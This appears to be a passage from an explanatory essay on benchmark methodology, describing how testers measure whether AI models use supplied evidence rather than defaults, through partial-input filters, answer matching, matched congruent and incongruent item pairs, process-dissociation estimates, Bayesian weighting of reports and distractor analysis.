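One response is to remove the items that models can answer without the evidence and test on the rest. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) describes an algorithm that removes items with detectable cues. The best score on SNLI, a language inference dataset, fell by 30 points on the items that remained.

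Asadi and colleagues propose a version called B-Clean. It runs every model under comparison without the images, removes each item that any of them answers correctly, and then runs them all on the remaining items with the images restored. When they applied it to GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, only 240 of MicroVQA's 1,042 items remained, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing.

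The filter can push a model's score below the 20% expected from random guessing, so GPT-5.1's low score doesn't show that it can't see. Suppose a model solves some items by looking and gives its default answer on the rest. If the filter removes every item on which the default is right, the default is always wrong on the items that remain, whereas a random guesser would still get about a fifth of the items it couldn't solve. The model can therefore score below chance without being worse at the task than a guesser. GPT-5.1 got about 37 of the 240 items right, where random guessing would average 48. A shortfall this large would happen by luck about one time in twenty, so the evidence that GPT-5.1 was truly below chance is only moderate.

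The filter also discards items that the model could have solved by looking. Take 1,000 items and a model that solves 300 by looking and whose default answer is correct on 440. If the two are unrelated, about 132 items fall into both groups, and the model scores 60.8% on the full test. The filter removes the 440 items, including those 132, and leaves 560. The model solves 168 of these by looking. In this case, the filtered score is 30%, the same as the share of all 1,000 items that the model solves by looking.

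But suppose the two groups overlap more, perhaps because some items are easy with or without the evidence. If 220 items are in both, the filter leaves only 80 that the model can solve by looking, and the model scores 14% on the remaining 560. It can still solve 30% of all the items by looking. The filtered score is less than half that because the filter removed most of the items the model could solve this way.

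Published figures allow a rough check of whether the groups are unrelated. If they are, and the default is stable, the score on the surviving items should equal (*f* − *g*)/(1 − *g*), where *f* is the full score and *g* is the blind score. This is the general correction for guessing, except that *g* is measured instead of assumed. The blind percentages and expected scores in this table are calculated from Asadi and colleagues' figures for GPT-5.1.

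| Benchmark | Items kept | Full score | Score without images | Expected score on kept items | Actual score on kept items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 32% | 15.4% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 39% | 41.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 54% | 67.1% |

The simple model does well on one benchmark and badly on the other two. On MicroVQA, the surviving items seem to be unusually hard to solve by looking at the images. On MMMU-Pro, they may be unusually easy, or GPT-5.1's guesses may have varied between runs, so that it got some items right that it had earlier guessed wrong. The published totals aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Even so, GPT-5.1 scored 67% on items that none of the three models had answered correctly without the images, which is strong evidence that it uses images on MMMU-Pro. Readers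 might doubt this if they saw only the headline figure of 70% to 80% of accuracy kept without images.

Luck also makes a benchmark look more compromised than it is. If three models guess at random on five-option items, at least one of them will be right on 49% of the items. B-Clean would therefore discard about half of MicroVQA even if every item required the image. It removed 77%, which is well above this, but the removed items include both leaks and lucky guesses. Repeating the blind run and removing only the items that a model consistently gets right would discard fewer good items.

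Ovcharov did this with the judicial exam, running Claude Haiku 4.5 on the options alone in eight different orders and dropping any item it got right at least five times. Someone guessing at random would get five or more right on 2.7% of items. The filter left 8,128 of the 11,990 items, and Haiku scored 20.4% on them without the questions, below the 25% chance level for the same reason as before. But a filter built with one model doesn't protect a test against a stronger one. GPT-5.6, which had played no part in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the remaining items without the questions.

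So B-Clean's score measures only how often a model is right with the images on items that it and its competitors got wrong without them. It doesn't estimate the share of the whole benchmark that the model solves by looking, and it can't be compared with random guessing in the usual way. Comparing GPT-5.1 with a model that wasn't used in the filtering would also be unfair, because the filter removed the items GPT-5.1 got right without images but didn't do the same for the other model. Asadi and colleagues warn against that comparison and say the scores are only relative. Even relative scores need some care with so few items. The two Gemini models finished about one percentage point apart on MicroVQA, a difference of two or three items. The same cautions apply to the shortcut-free subset of WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge.

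Testers can avoid some of these problems by choosing items based on the items' own properties rather than on whether the tested model got them wrong. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) describes an attempt to do this on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos. Hand-written rules removed 54% of the questions, using statistics such as how close an object's size was to the average for its type. For one model, the gap between its scores with and without the video widened from 19.2 to 26.0 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 19.4, so the improvement came from which questions were removed. Anyone who filters a benchmark could report this comparison with little extra work.

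### Changing the format instead

Ovcharov's most encouraging result came from the four-option questions in LEXam, which are taken from Swiss university law exams and needed no filter. Their options are references such as "i and iii" to statements in the question, so they have no legal content for a model to recognise. Without the question, GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8%, about chance. Ovcharov also tried to repair ordinary options by replacing the distractors with true legal statements from other items, but this worked less well. Sonnet's blind score fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, which is below chance, so a model could still gain an advantage by learning to avoid the answer that looks right.

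Chandak and colleagues propose dropping the answer options. In *answer matching*, the model writes its own answer, and a second model decides whether it means the same as the reference answer. On a set of mathematics problems, they measured how well several grading methods agreed with a rule-based checker, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Multiple choice scored 0.26, mostly because it gave credit for problems that the model couldn't solve without the options. A small matching model scored 0.97. On two tests with answers in ordinary language, good matching models agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other.

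The change also altered the models' ranking and left them more room to improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores fell by more than 20 points, and the best model tested scored 60%. Grading cost no more than with multiple choice, because models wrote shorter answers when they had no options to discuss. The main drawback was that over half the questions were unusable, because they had several correct answers or didn't make clear what sort of answer was wanted without the options. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher by giving vague or multiple answers.

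Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, keep the options but make them harder to eliminate. They pool the options for several questions on the same passage into one list, and the model has to assign each question its own answer. With five four-option questions, the chance of guessing all five correctly falls from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2 million. On QuALITY, a test with long passages, the strongest model lost 3 percentage points and the weakest lost 24. Padding the list with answers from unrelated questions caused no such loss, so the list's length didn't explain the drop, and the weaker models had been getting credit for ruling out poor distractors.

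Neither format forces a model to use the passage or image. The model that recalled the answer could write "to draw out the salt" without being given any options. Eltahir and colleagues found that pooling made RACE, a school reading test, harder but no more dependent on reading. When the passages were removed, models lost an average of 43% of their accuracy in the ordinary format and 37% in the pooled one.

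### Reading the model's reasoning or its internal state

Testers can't replace these indirect methods by reading the model's reasoning. Most leading models write out some reasoning, and it often mentions the evidence, but Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the reasoning models produced with an image and without one. A description of a shadow on the left lung is therefore not proof that the model used an image.

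A model's reasoning may be most useful for suggesting experiments. Balepur and colleagues (2025) checked that the reasoning usually predicted the model's final answer and mentioned obvious clues planted in the options. They treat it as soft evidence, which seems right, because passing these checks doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the answer. In one item about exothermic reactions, Gemini 2.5 Pro saw only the options and picked "car engine", reasoning that the other three belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced "car engine" with "gas stove", the model picked "glass bottle" instead, which confirmed the reason it had given.

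Checking the reasoning behind correct answers alone introduces another selection effect. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for it. Let *A* be 1 if an answer responds when the tester intervenes on the reasoning and 0 if it doesn't, and let *C* be 1 if the answer is correct. The rate among correct answers then differs from the rate among all answers by

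Cov(A, C) / P(C)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to go together. Suppose that half of all answers respond, 60% are correct, and 36% are both. The covariance is 0.36 − 0.50 × 0.60, or 0.06, and dividing by 0.60 gives a bias of 10 points. A tester who looked only at correct answers would report that 60% of them depend on the reasoning, when the figure for all answers is 50%.

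Internal measurements have a different weakness. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to predict from two open models' internal activity whether an answer given with an image was "mirage-like". Some probes that compared activity with and without the image were right more than 95% of the time on VQA-RAD, a radiology test.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model used an image, so the probes were trained to predict a proxy. Ben-Levi and colleagues labeled an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image. A model that used an X-ray to confirm its first expectation would get the same label as one that ignored the X-ray. The probes may well detect something real about how models process images, and Ben-Levi and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. But even an accurate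 probe can't resolve this ambiguity if its training labels come from a partial-input test. To resolve it, the tester needs items on which using the image and ignoring it lead to different answers.

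## Building paired items that set the default against the evidence

Testers usually write these items in pairs that differ only in the decisive evidence, and therefore in the correct answer. A model that uses the evidence changes its answer between the two items, while a model that relies on a default gives the same answer to both and gets at least one wrong.

Linguists have long compared *minimal pairs*, sentences that differ in one targeted way, such as "Mary is sad" and "Mary are sad". Pasternak explains in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) that this controls for irrelevant differences such as length and word frequency. In 2020, Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed *contrast sets* for language-processing benchmarks, which experts create by editing test items just enough to change the correct answers. Srikanth and Rudinger's rewritten premises,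 the BBQ test of social bias, and the matched harmful and benign prompts in refusal tests follow the same principle.

### Writing a pair

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model applies a stated rule to the facts in a passage.

> Divers raised an iron cannon from the harbour last spring, and the museum has kept it in a tank of water since. The museum dries old iron only after a full week in which no new salt comes out. The conservator reports that new salt came out last week.

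Under the museum's rule, what should the staff do now?

- A. Keep it in the tank
- B. Take it out to dry

The tester first measures the model's default by deleting the last sentence of the passage. Nothing left in the passage settles the question, so the model has to fall back on its default. Suppose the tester runs this version 20 times, swapping the options in half the runs, and the model picks "Keep it in the tank" 18 times. This default is sensible because keeping the iron wet is the cautious choice, and the test isn't meant to penalize it.

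Adding one word then produces the other version.

| Version | Last sentence | Key |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent | The conservator reports that new salt came out last week. | Keep it in the tank |
| Incongruent | The conservator reports that no new salt came out last week. | Take it out to dry |

A model could still get both versions right without applying the rule. The word "no" might push it towards one option, or it could match "no new salt" to the same phrase in the rule. So the tester writes a second wording, in which the conservator reports that the salt "had not stopped" or "had stopped" coming out by the start of last week. In this wording, the negative version is the one where the cannon should stay in the tank. The tester also swaps the order of the options, in case of position bias, and in some versions replaces the conservator with a museum volunteer. Crossing the evidence, wording,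 option order and source gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions, eight for each correct answer.

Because these features vary separately, the tester can see which of them the answer depends on. Suppose the model gets all eight congruent versions right but, of the incongruent ones, only the four in which the conservator makes the report. The model seems to believe an expert and ignore a volunteer. If the tester had quoted only the conservator, they would have concluded that the model always used the evidence, and if only the volunteer, that it never did.

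Crossing the features can also expose a flaw in the design. Fitch used four versions of each word pair to separate the effects of word preference, label and position. These versions also provide a fourth figure, which should be close to zero. It measures whether putting the older document first makes the model favour "Waterfall", whichever word that document recommends. Fitch excluded one of the 15 candidate pairs because this figure was too large in one condition.

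A large benchmark doesn't need all 16 versions of every item, as long as each order, wording and source appears equally often with each key.

Finally, the tester gives the items to people, each of whom sees only one version. If people give the same answer whichever version they see, the item is flawed. For example, some people might refuse to dry a valuable cannon on a volunteer's word. A model that also refused would be reading the passage reasonably, so the tester should rewrite or drop that version.

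### Scoring the pairs

The *pair score* is the share of matched pairs in which the model gets both versions right. A model with a fixed default scores 0, although its ordinary accuracy on the same items is 50%. A model that guesses at random between two options scores 25%, because it has a one-in-two chance of getting each version right. With four options, it scores about 6%.

A pair score of 25% is therefore ambiguous. A coin-flipper would get it, but so would a model that uses the evidence on a quarter of the pairs and gives a fixed default on the rest. Counting the pairs with two wrong answers distinguishes them. The coin-flipper gets both versions wrong in 25% of pairs, while the model with the default never does, because its default is right on one version of every pair.

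Pair scoring gives no credit when evidence moves a model towards the right answer without changing its choice. Pasternak used a more sensitive rule to test whether models understand emphasis. After the question "Who did Phil give a book to?", the model had to choose between "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator". Each of the 282 pairs of sentences appeared in both orders. Pasternak added the log probabilities of the correct answer's letter across the two orders and compared the total with that of the wrong answer's letter.

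Suppose a model gives A a probability of 90% when A is correct and 70% when B is correct. It picks A both times, so it fails pair scoring. But it passes Pasternak's rule, because the probabilities of the correct letters multiply to 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, while those of the wrong letters multiply to 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. Pasternak's rule is better for detecting whether a model is sensitive to the evidence at all. The pair score is closer to what users would experience, since they see the answer and not the probabilities.

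Pasternak's items also show why the evidence itself should change. Each pair of sentences came with only one context, so the same sentence was always correct. When Pasternak removed the contexts, the larger models tended to score slightly above chance, so they could recognise some of the correct sentences without context. Scores with context were much higher, so this bias can't explain the main result. Adding a second context that made the other sentence correct would have cancelled the bias.

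### Estimating the evidence-use rate

Matched pairs can also give an estimate of *u*, the evidence-use rate, where a partial-input test gives only a range. Suppose that the evidence determines the model's answer on a share *u* of two-option items, and that these answers are always right. On the other items, the model gives its default with probability *b* and picks the other option the rest of the time. Its accuracy on congruent items, A_c, and on incongruent items, A_i, will be

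A_c = u + (1 − u)b

A_i = u + (1 − u)(1 − b)

Adding the two equations removes *b* and leaves A_c + A_i = 1 + u, so

u = A_c + A_i − 1

The strength of the default doesn't affect *u* because an answer that ignores the evidence is right on exactly one version of each pair. In matched pairs, *u* also equals the share of pairs with both versions right minus the share with both wrong. The coin-flipper gets both right in 25% of pairs and both wrong in 25%, so its *u* is zero.

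A model that gets 95% of congruent items and 45% of incongruent items right has an evidence-use rate of 0.95 + 0.45 − 1 = 0.40. If 90% of the items in an ordinary test were congruent, the same model would score 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. A reader could not tell from that score that the evidence had determined only 40% of the answers. The equations also give *b* = (0.95 − 0.40)/0.60, or about 92%.

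With more than two options, an answer that departs from the default can land on any of the *k* − 1 others. The share of congruent items that the model gets wrong, 1 − A_c, shows how often this happens. If these guesses are spread evenly, then 1/(*k* − 1) of them will match the key on incongruent items, so

u = A_i − (1 − A_c)/(k − 1)

For a four-option test with accuracies of 80% and 45%, this gives 0.45 − 0.20/3, or about 0.38. But the guesses may not be spread evenly. If two options are absurd, nearly all the non-default guesses could land on the correct answer, and *u* would be about 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25. If none of them did, *u* would be 0.45. A tester who doesn't know how a model guesses should report the range from 0.25 to 0.45.

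The estimate needs a fair number of items. For two-option items, its standard error is

√[A_c(1 − A_c)/n_c + A_i(1 − A_i)/n_i]

where n_c and n_i are the numbers of congruent and incongruent items. With 100 of each and accuracies of 95% and 45%, this is about 0.05, so the 95% confidence interval for *u* runs from roughly 0.29 to 0.51. Halving the error requires four times as many items. The formula treats the two sets of items as independent. Matching usually makes the error slightly larger, because a model that uses the evidence on one version of a pair will tend to use it on the other. Testers can allow for this by scoring each pair as 1 if both answers are right, 0 if one is and −1 if neither is, and calculating the standard error from those scores. Running the 16 cannon versions doesn't count as having 16 separate items.

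### Process dissociation in memory research

The psychologist Larry Jacoby introduced this kind of estimate in 1991 under the name *process dissociation*. Balota (2026), in *Attention, memory and consciousness*, describes the problem it addressed. People may say they have seen a word before because they recollect seeing it, or because it merely feels familiar. Psychologists had tried to find tasks that relied on only one of these processes, but critics could always argue that the other also played a part. Jacoby instead accepted that both processes affect a task, and compared a condition in which they lead to the same response with one in which they conflict.

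In one experiment, people read some words or worked them out from anagrams, and then heard other words. In the "inclusion" test, they had to say "old" to any word from either phase. In the "exclusion" test, they had to say "old" only to words they had heard. Calling a word from the reading phase "old" was correct in the inclusion test, and either recollection or familiarity could produce that response. In the exclusion test it was a mistake, which people would make if the word felt familiar and they didn't recollect where it came from. If *R* is the probability of recollection and *F* that of familiarity, the rates of saying "old" to these words are

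Inclusion = R + (1 − R)F

Exclusion = (1 − R)F

Subtracting the exclusion rate from the inclusion rate gives *R*. In the AI version, accuracy on congruent items corresponds to the inclusion rate, and the error rate on incongruent items corresponds to the exclusion rate. Subtracting the second from the first gives *u* = A_c − (1 − A_i).

Lindsay and Jacoby later applied the method to the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word. The word "red" is congruent in red ink and incongruent in blue ink. People made few errors at their own pace, so accuracy was informative only for responses made by a deadline. The estimated influence of reading the word fell from 0.56 when most words were congruent to 0.30 when most were incongruent. The estimate for naming the colour barely changed, from 0.84 to 0.88.

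That pattern is the main kind of evidence for the method. If the two estimates measure different processes, a change that should affect only one process should not change the estimate of the other. Balota cites a review of 20 studies of memory in which factors such as divided attention and ageing changed the recollection estimate by an average of 0.24 and the familiarity estimate by 0.002. AI testers could run a similar check, for instance by putting the decisive sentence in a longer passage, which should lower *u* without changing *b*.

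### When the assumptions fail

The estimate of *u* assumes that the model uses the evidence equally often on congruent and incongruent items. It might not. A passage that contradicts a model's expectations could prompt it to look more closely, or the model could dismiss the passage as a mistake. If the true rates are u_c on congruent items and u_i on incongruent ones, the two-option formula gives

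b × u_i + (1 − b) × u_c

With a strong default, the estimate is close to the rate of evidence use on the incongruent items alone. Suppose the model uses the evidence on 60% of incongruent items and 20% of congruent ones, and *b* is 90%. The estimate is then 56%, although the average of the two rates is 40%. On a test with mostly congruent items, the true rate would be closer to 20%.

Psychologists have found that this assumption often fails for people. In *Invariance violations and the CNI model of moral judgments*, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer tested it in a related model, which estimates how often people's responses to moral dilemmas follow consequences, moral norms or a general preference for doing nothing. The assumption failed in both experiments. Klauer and colleagues had earlier found several strong violations in process-dissociation models of the Stroop task, memory and racial bias.

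A two-option test produces only two accuracies, which aren't enough to estimate a separate rate of evidence use for each kind of item. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer let people skip a dilemma when they were uncertain, which added a skip rate for each condition. Their test can be adapted for AI if a model skips only when it hasn't used the evidence, and is then equally likely to skip either kind of item. Under those assumptions, a model that skips 12% of congruent items and 6% of incongruent ones neglected the evidence twice as often on the congruent items. The model in the last example would produce these rates if it skipped 15% of the time when it hadn't used the evidence. The check would mislead if the model skipped items because the evidence surprised it.

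The most disputed assumption of process dissociation is that the two processes are independent. Curran and Hintzman found that estimates of recollection and familiarity were correlated. Jacoby and Shrout replied that averaging over items or people can create such correlations even if the processes are independent on each trial, and a later analysis by Rouder and colleagues supported their reply. Curran and Hintzman also found that longer study time raised recollection but lowered familiarity, which the method did not predict. Jacoby blamed the instructions, which could have led people to complete a word with whatever came to mind and then check whether they recognised it. He reproduced the result with the original instructions and removed it with new ones. In *Invariance in Automatic Influences of Memory* (1998), he presented this work as a step towards a user's guide for the method.

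The reply is fair, but it means the estimates can depend on a strategy the tester doesn't see. *Some Problems With the Process-Dissociation Approach to Memory* reports that the familiarity estimate also changed with the mix of words in the test and with whether people's attention was divided, although familiarity is supposed to be automatic.

The independence dispute matters less for AI testing because *u* doesn't assume independence. Subtracting the exclusion rate from the inclusion rate gives *R* whether or not recollection and familiarity are related, and the same is true of *u*. Independence matters for *b*, which describes the default only on items where the model didn't use the evidence. If a model neglects the evidence mainly when its default is strong, *b* will overstate the default's strength on the other items. The blind run is a partial check. If the model gave its default on 75%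 of items with the evidence withheld, but *b* is 92%, the processes are probably related, or removing the evidence changed how the model guesses.

The tester must also know the default answer to each item, unless the items are matched two-option pairs. Suppose a tester writes 100 congruent and 100 incongruent items separately, but misjudges the default on 20 of the incongruent items, whose keys actually agree with it. A model that ignores the evidence and always gives the default answer will get 100% of the congruent items right and 20% of the incongruent ones. The formula then gives an evidence-use rate of 20%, when the true rate is zero. In matched pairs, the same mistake would also make the model fail the 20 partner items, so its congruent accuracy would fall to 80% and the estimate would correctly be zero.

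### An image test built against common sense

*Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) introduced *ContraSense*, a set of images that contradict common-sense expectations, such as a black banana, a cat larger than a house and a burning ice cube. GPT-4.1 wrote the captions and questions, and an image generator drew the scenes. Five people then checked about 18,000 candidates, kept 4,698 and repaired questions that gave away their answers, such as one asking for the colour of "the green tiger". The researchers used nearly the same procedure to make a comparison set of ordinary images.

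They also measured the default by replacing each picture with noise. The models still averaged more than 95% correct on a common-sense question about the ordinary images, but they did much worse on the corresponding question about the strange images, so guessing what is usual was no longer enough.

With the real pictures, all eight models scored lower on the strange images than on the ordinary ones. GPT-4.1 did best, with 60% on the strange images and 86% on the ordinary ones. DeepSeek-VL-7B dropped the most, from 81% on the ordinary images to 36% on the strange ones. People scored 96% on the strange images, which suggests the pictures were clear enough to answer from.

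The scoring makes the drops look larger than they would on an ordinary test. Each image has six five-option questions, and its score is the model's worst result among them. If errors were independent, GPT-4.1's two scores would correspond to about 92% and 98% accuracy on a single question, so a fall of 26 points per image could come from a fall of about 6 points per question.

For the same reason, the scores can't go into the formula for *u*. The two sets of images also aren't matched pairs, because they show different scenes and the researchers replaced one of the six questions for the ordinary images. Strange pictures may be harder to recognise even for a model that never falls back on common sense. A closer test would show the same kitchen with a yellow banana in one image and a black banana in the other, and ask for the banana's colour both times. All eight models are from 2025 or earlier,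 so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

### Models with different defaults

Lin and colleagues assumed that all models share the same common-sense expectations. That is plausible for the colour of bananas, but models' defaults can differ widely when sources disagree. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios to find which features of a report affect the models' answers.

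In one experiment, two sources made conflicting reports. One source had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports, and the other in four of eight. The researchers swapped only these records and measured how much the models' choices changed. A score of 100 means the model always switched to the source that now had the better record, and a score of zero means the swap had no overall effect. In separate requests, the researchers asked the models which source had the better record. They used the same method to test whether it mattered if reports came from separate observations or a shared one, and when the reported events took place. The table gives results for the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

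| Model | Identifies the better record | Effect of swapping records (points) | Effect of separate observations (points) | Effect of event time (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 |

All five models could almost always identify the more reliable source, but the effect of source reliability on their choices ranged from none to a complete reversal. Asking a model whether it has noticed the evidence is therefore a poor substitute for changing the evidence and checking whether its answer changes. Given a trusted record that settled the question, the same models were right at least 96.8% of the time, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed these differences.

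Changing the order of the reports moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points in one direction and InternVL3.5-14B's by 39 points in the other. Items that set one model's default against the evidence would therefore reward the other model's default. Fully matched two-option pairs avoid this problem because any fixed answer is right on one version and wrong on the other. With four options, a model might always give an answer that matches neither key. Both accuracies would then be zero, and the formula for *u* would give −0.33. Testers should therefore run the blind test on every model they compare.

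Evidence use also depends on the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts for Qwen3.5-27B, the effect of swapping the sources' records rose from 1 point to 26. Organising those facts by source made little difference, but adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64 points. Qwen3.5-9B stayed below 1 point with the same additions. A model's evidence-use rate with one prompt may therefore not carry over to another.

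If nothing else favoured either report, a model should always choose the one from a source that has been right seven times out of eight over one from a source no better than a coin flip. GPT-6 Sol did this. But its choices don't show how confident it was, because it could have thought the better source was 88% likely to be right or only 51%.

### Evidence that shifts the odds

When evidence makes an answer more likely without settling it, reversing the evidence may not change the correct answer. Suppose a statement has a 75% chance of being true before a report arrives, and the report is right 65% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a report that supports the statement multiplies its odds by 65/35, which raises the probability to 85%. A report that contradicts it divides the odds by 65/35, which lowers the probability to 62%. "True" is the best answer in both cases, so a model that ignores the report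 gets full marks on a true-or-false item.

The tester has to ask for probabilities instead.

| How the model treats the report | Stated probability if the report supports the statement | Stated probability if the report contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 75% | 75% |
| Gives it half the correct weight | 80% | 69% |
| Gives it the correct weight | 85% | 62% |
| Gives it twice the correct weight | 91% | 47% |

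The weight is easiest to calculate on a scale of log odds, where logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)]. If *r* is the report's reliability, and the model states probabilities q₁ when the report supports the statement and q₂ when it contradicts it, then

weight = [logit(q₁) − logit(q₂)] / [2 × logit(r)]

A weight of 1 is correct, and a weight of 0 means the model ignored the report. Subtracting removes any fixed leaning towards "true", just as adding the two accuracies did for *u*. Unlike *u*, the weight can exceed 1, so this test can also detect a model that relies too much on the evidence.

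*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) used a more complex version to test whether models take into account when reports share a source. Two sources each made three reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, and each report was right 65% of the time. The reports from one source could be independent of each other, partly dependent or exact copies. The prompts stated all the relevant numbers, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability for each of the 2,976 cases.

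The weights below are for three agreeing reports from one source, in units of one independent report. The exact weight would be 3 if the reports were independent and 1 if they were copies. Dependence is the correlation between the errors in a source's reports.

| Model | Weight at a dependence of 0.3 | Weight at a dependence of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | 1.70 | 1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.70 | 1.27 |
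| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.70 | 1.28 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.64 | 2.18 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.67 | 0.78 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight, and even counted three copies of one report as nearly three separate reports. GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the initial probability. The weights for Haiku and Luna are rough averages, because their answers didn't follow the formula closely. The differences between models may partly reflect their settings, since Opus and Sol used low reasoning effort while Haiku and Luna ran without extended reasoning.

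Shao and colleagues then told the models to count only the earliest report from each source. This rule suits copied reports, but it discards useful evidence when the reports are independent. In the independent cases, Opus and Sol followed the instruction every time, and their answers moved further from the exact probabilities. Luna's answers matched the rule in only 165 of 744 cases, yet they moved closer to the exact probabilities on average. So checking whether a model follows a rule for using evidence is different from checking whether it uses the evidence well.

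Another graded test keeps the evidence the same and varies the starting probability. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) has models estimate how likely a condition is after a positive test result. For a test that detects 90% of true cases and gives false alarms in 10% of the others, the correct answer is 8% if the condition affects 1% of people, 50% if it affects 10%, and 79% if it affects 30%. On the log-odds scale, a model's answers should rise one for one with the starting probability, giving a slope of 1, while a model that ignores how common the condition is has a slope of zero. A model with a slope of 1 could still misjudge the strength of the test result by a constant amount.

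The way the tester asks for a probability can also change the model's answer. In one of Jhang's experiments, asking models to weight several estimates instead of just listing them increased their average error on problems of this kind by 2.75 percentage points. Both versions of a graded pair should therefore ask for the probability in exactly the same way.

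## What the wrong options reveal

Most of the methods described so far require new items or extra runs, but testers can also learn from answers they already have. A multiple-choice test records which wrong option each model chose, information that right-or-wrong scoring discards. Wrong answers spread across the distractors when models guess at random, but cluster on one when many models share a default.

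### Counting the choices

Classical distractor analysis starts with a table of how many test-takers chose each option, split by their total score. Here are three invented items that 100 models answered. The correct answer to each is B.

| Item | Models | A | B (key) | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weaker 50 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | Stronger 50 | 3 | 41 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Weaker 50 | 26 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
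| 2 | Stronger 50 | 7 | 41 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Weaker 50 | 26 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Stronger 50 | 43 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary scoring doesn't distinguish item 1 from item 2, because 61 models got each of them right. But the 39 wrong answers to item 1 are spread evenly across the three distractors, as random guesses would be, while 33 of the 39 models that missed item 2 chose A. Most of the models that missed item 2 probably share a default or a misconception. On item 3, the weaker models answered exactly as they did on item 2, but nearly all the stronger models also chose A, which suggests that A is correct and the answer key is wrong.

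An even spread of wrong answers can come from fixed habits as well as from random guessing. The table for item 1 would look the same if a third of the failing models always picked A when they didn't know the answer, a third always picked C and a third always picked D. Repeated runs with shuffled options would distinguish the two.

Testers usually summarise each option with its point-biserial correlation, which measures whether people who chose it did well on the test as a whole. Forthmann, Förster and colleagues (2020), in *How Much g Is in the Distractor?*, give the formula for a distractor D:

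r = [(M_D − M) / S] × √[P_D / (1 − P_D)]

M_D is the average total score of the test-takers who chose D, M is the average for all test-takers, S is the standard deviation of the scores, and P_D is the share who chose D. A good distractor has a negative correlation. If every weaker model in the example scored 50% on the test and every stronger one scored 70%, option A's correlation would be −0.21 on item 1, −0.40 on item 2 and +0.37 on item 3.

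A positive correlation can be a false alarm on a hard item. Suppose 10 models choose the key and average 85% on the test, 40 choose a clever distractor and average 64%, and 50 choose other options and average 52%. The overall average is about 60%, so the distractor has a positive correlation even though the models that chose the key scored far higher. Forthmann and colleagues describe a version of the correlation that avoids this by comparing those who chose the distractor only with those who chose the key.

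The other warning sign is a distractor that hardly anyone picks, because a four-option item with two distractors that everyone can dismiss is effectively a two-option item. Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed (2009), in *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions*, counted a distractor as working if at least 5% of students chose it and it attracted more of the bottom 27% of students than of the top 27%. In seven nursing tests, only 52% of 1,542 distractors met both criteria, and 10% were never chosen.

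The 5% rule needs adjusting for AI benchmarks that leading models have nearly mastered. *Rarely selected distractors in high stakes medical multiple-choice examinations* reports that the easier an item is, the more of its distractors go unused. If 97% of models get an item right, no distractor can reach 5%, even if models that lack the relevant knowledge would often pick it. Testers could instead look at how the errors divide among the distractors, or include weaker models.

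### When strong models agree on a wrong answer

Convergence among strong models is weaker evidence of a wrong answer key than item 3 suggests, because strong models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard and 42% of the time on the larger one, which has more options per question. Random errors would have matched 33% and 13% of the time, respectively. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers and architectures.

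Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key. Both leaderboards used questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and expert reviewers have found wrong answers in its key. Two models that both answer one of these questions correctly count as making the same mistake.

Models often choose the same wrong option, so a majority vote doesn't reliably identify the right answer either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same distractor 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer. A tester who corrected answer keys by majority vote would therefore replace some correct keys with wrong answers that many models share.

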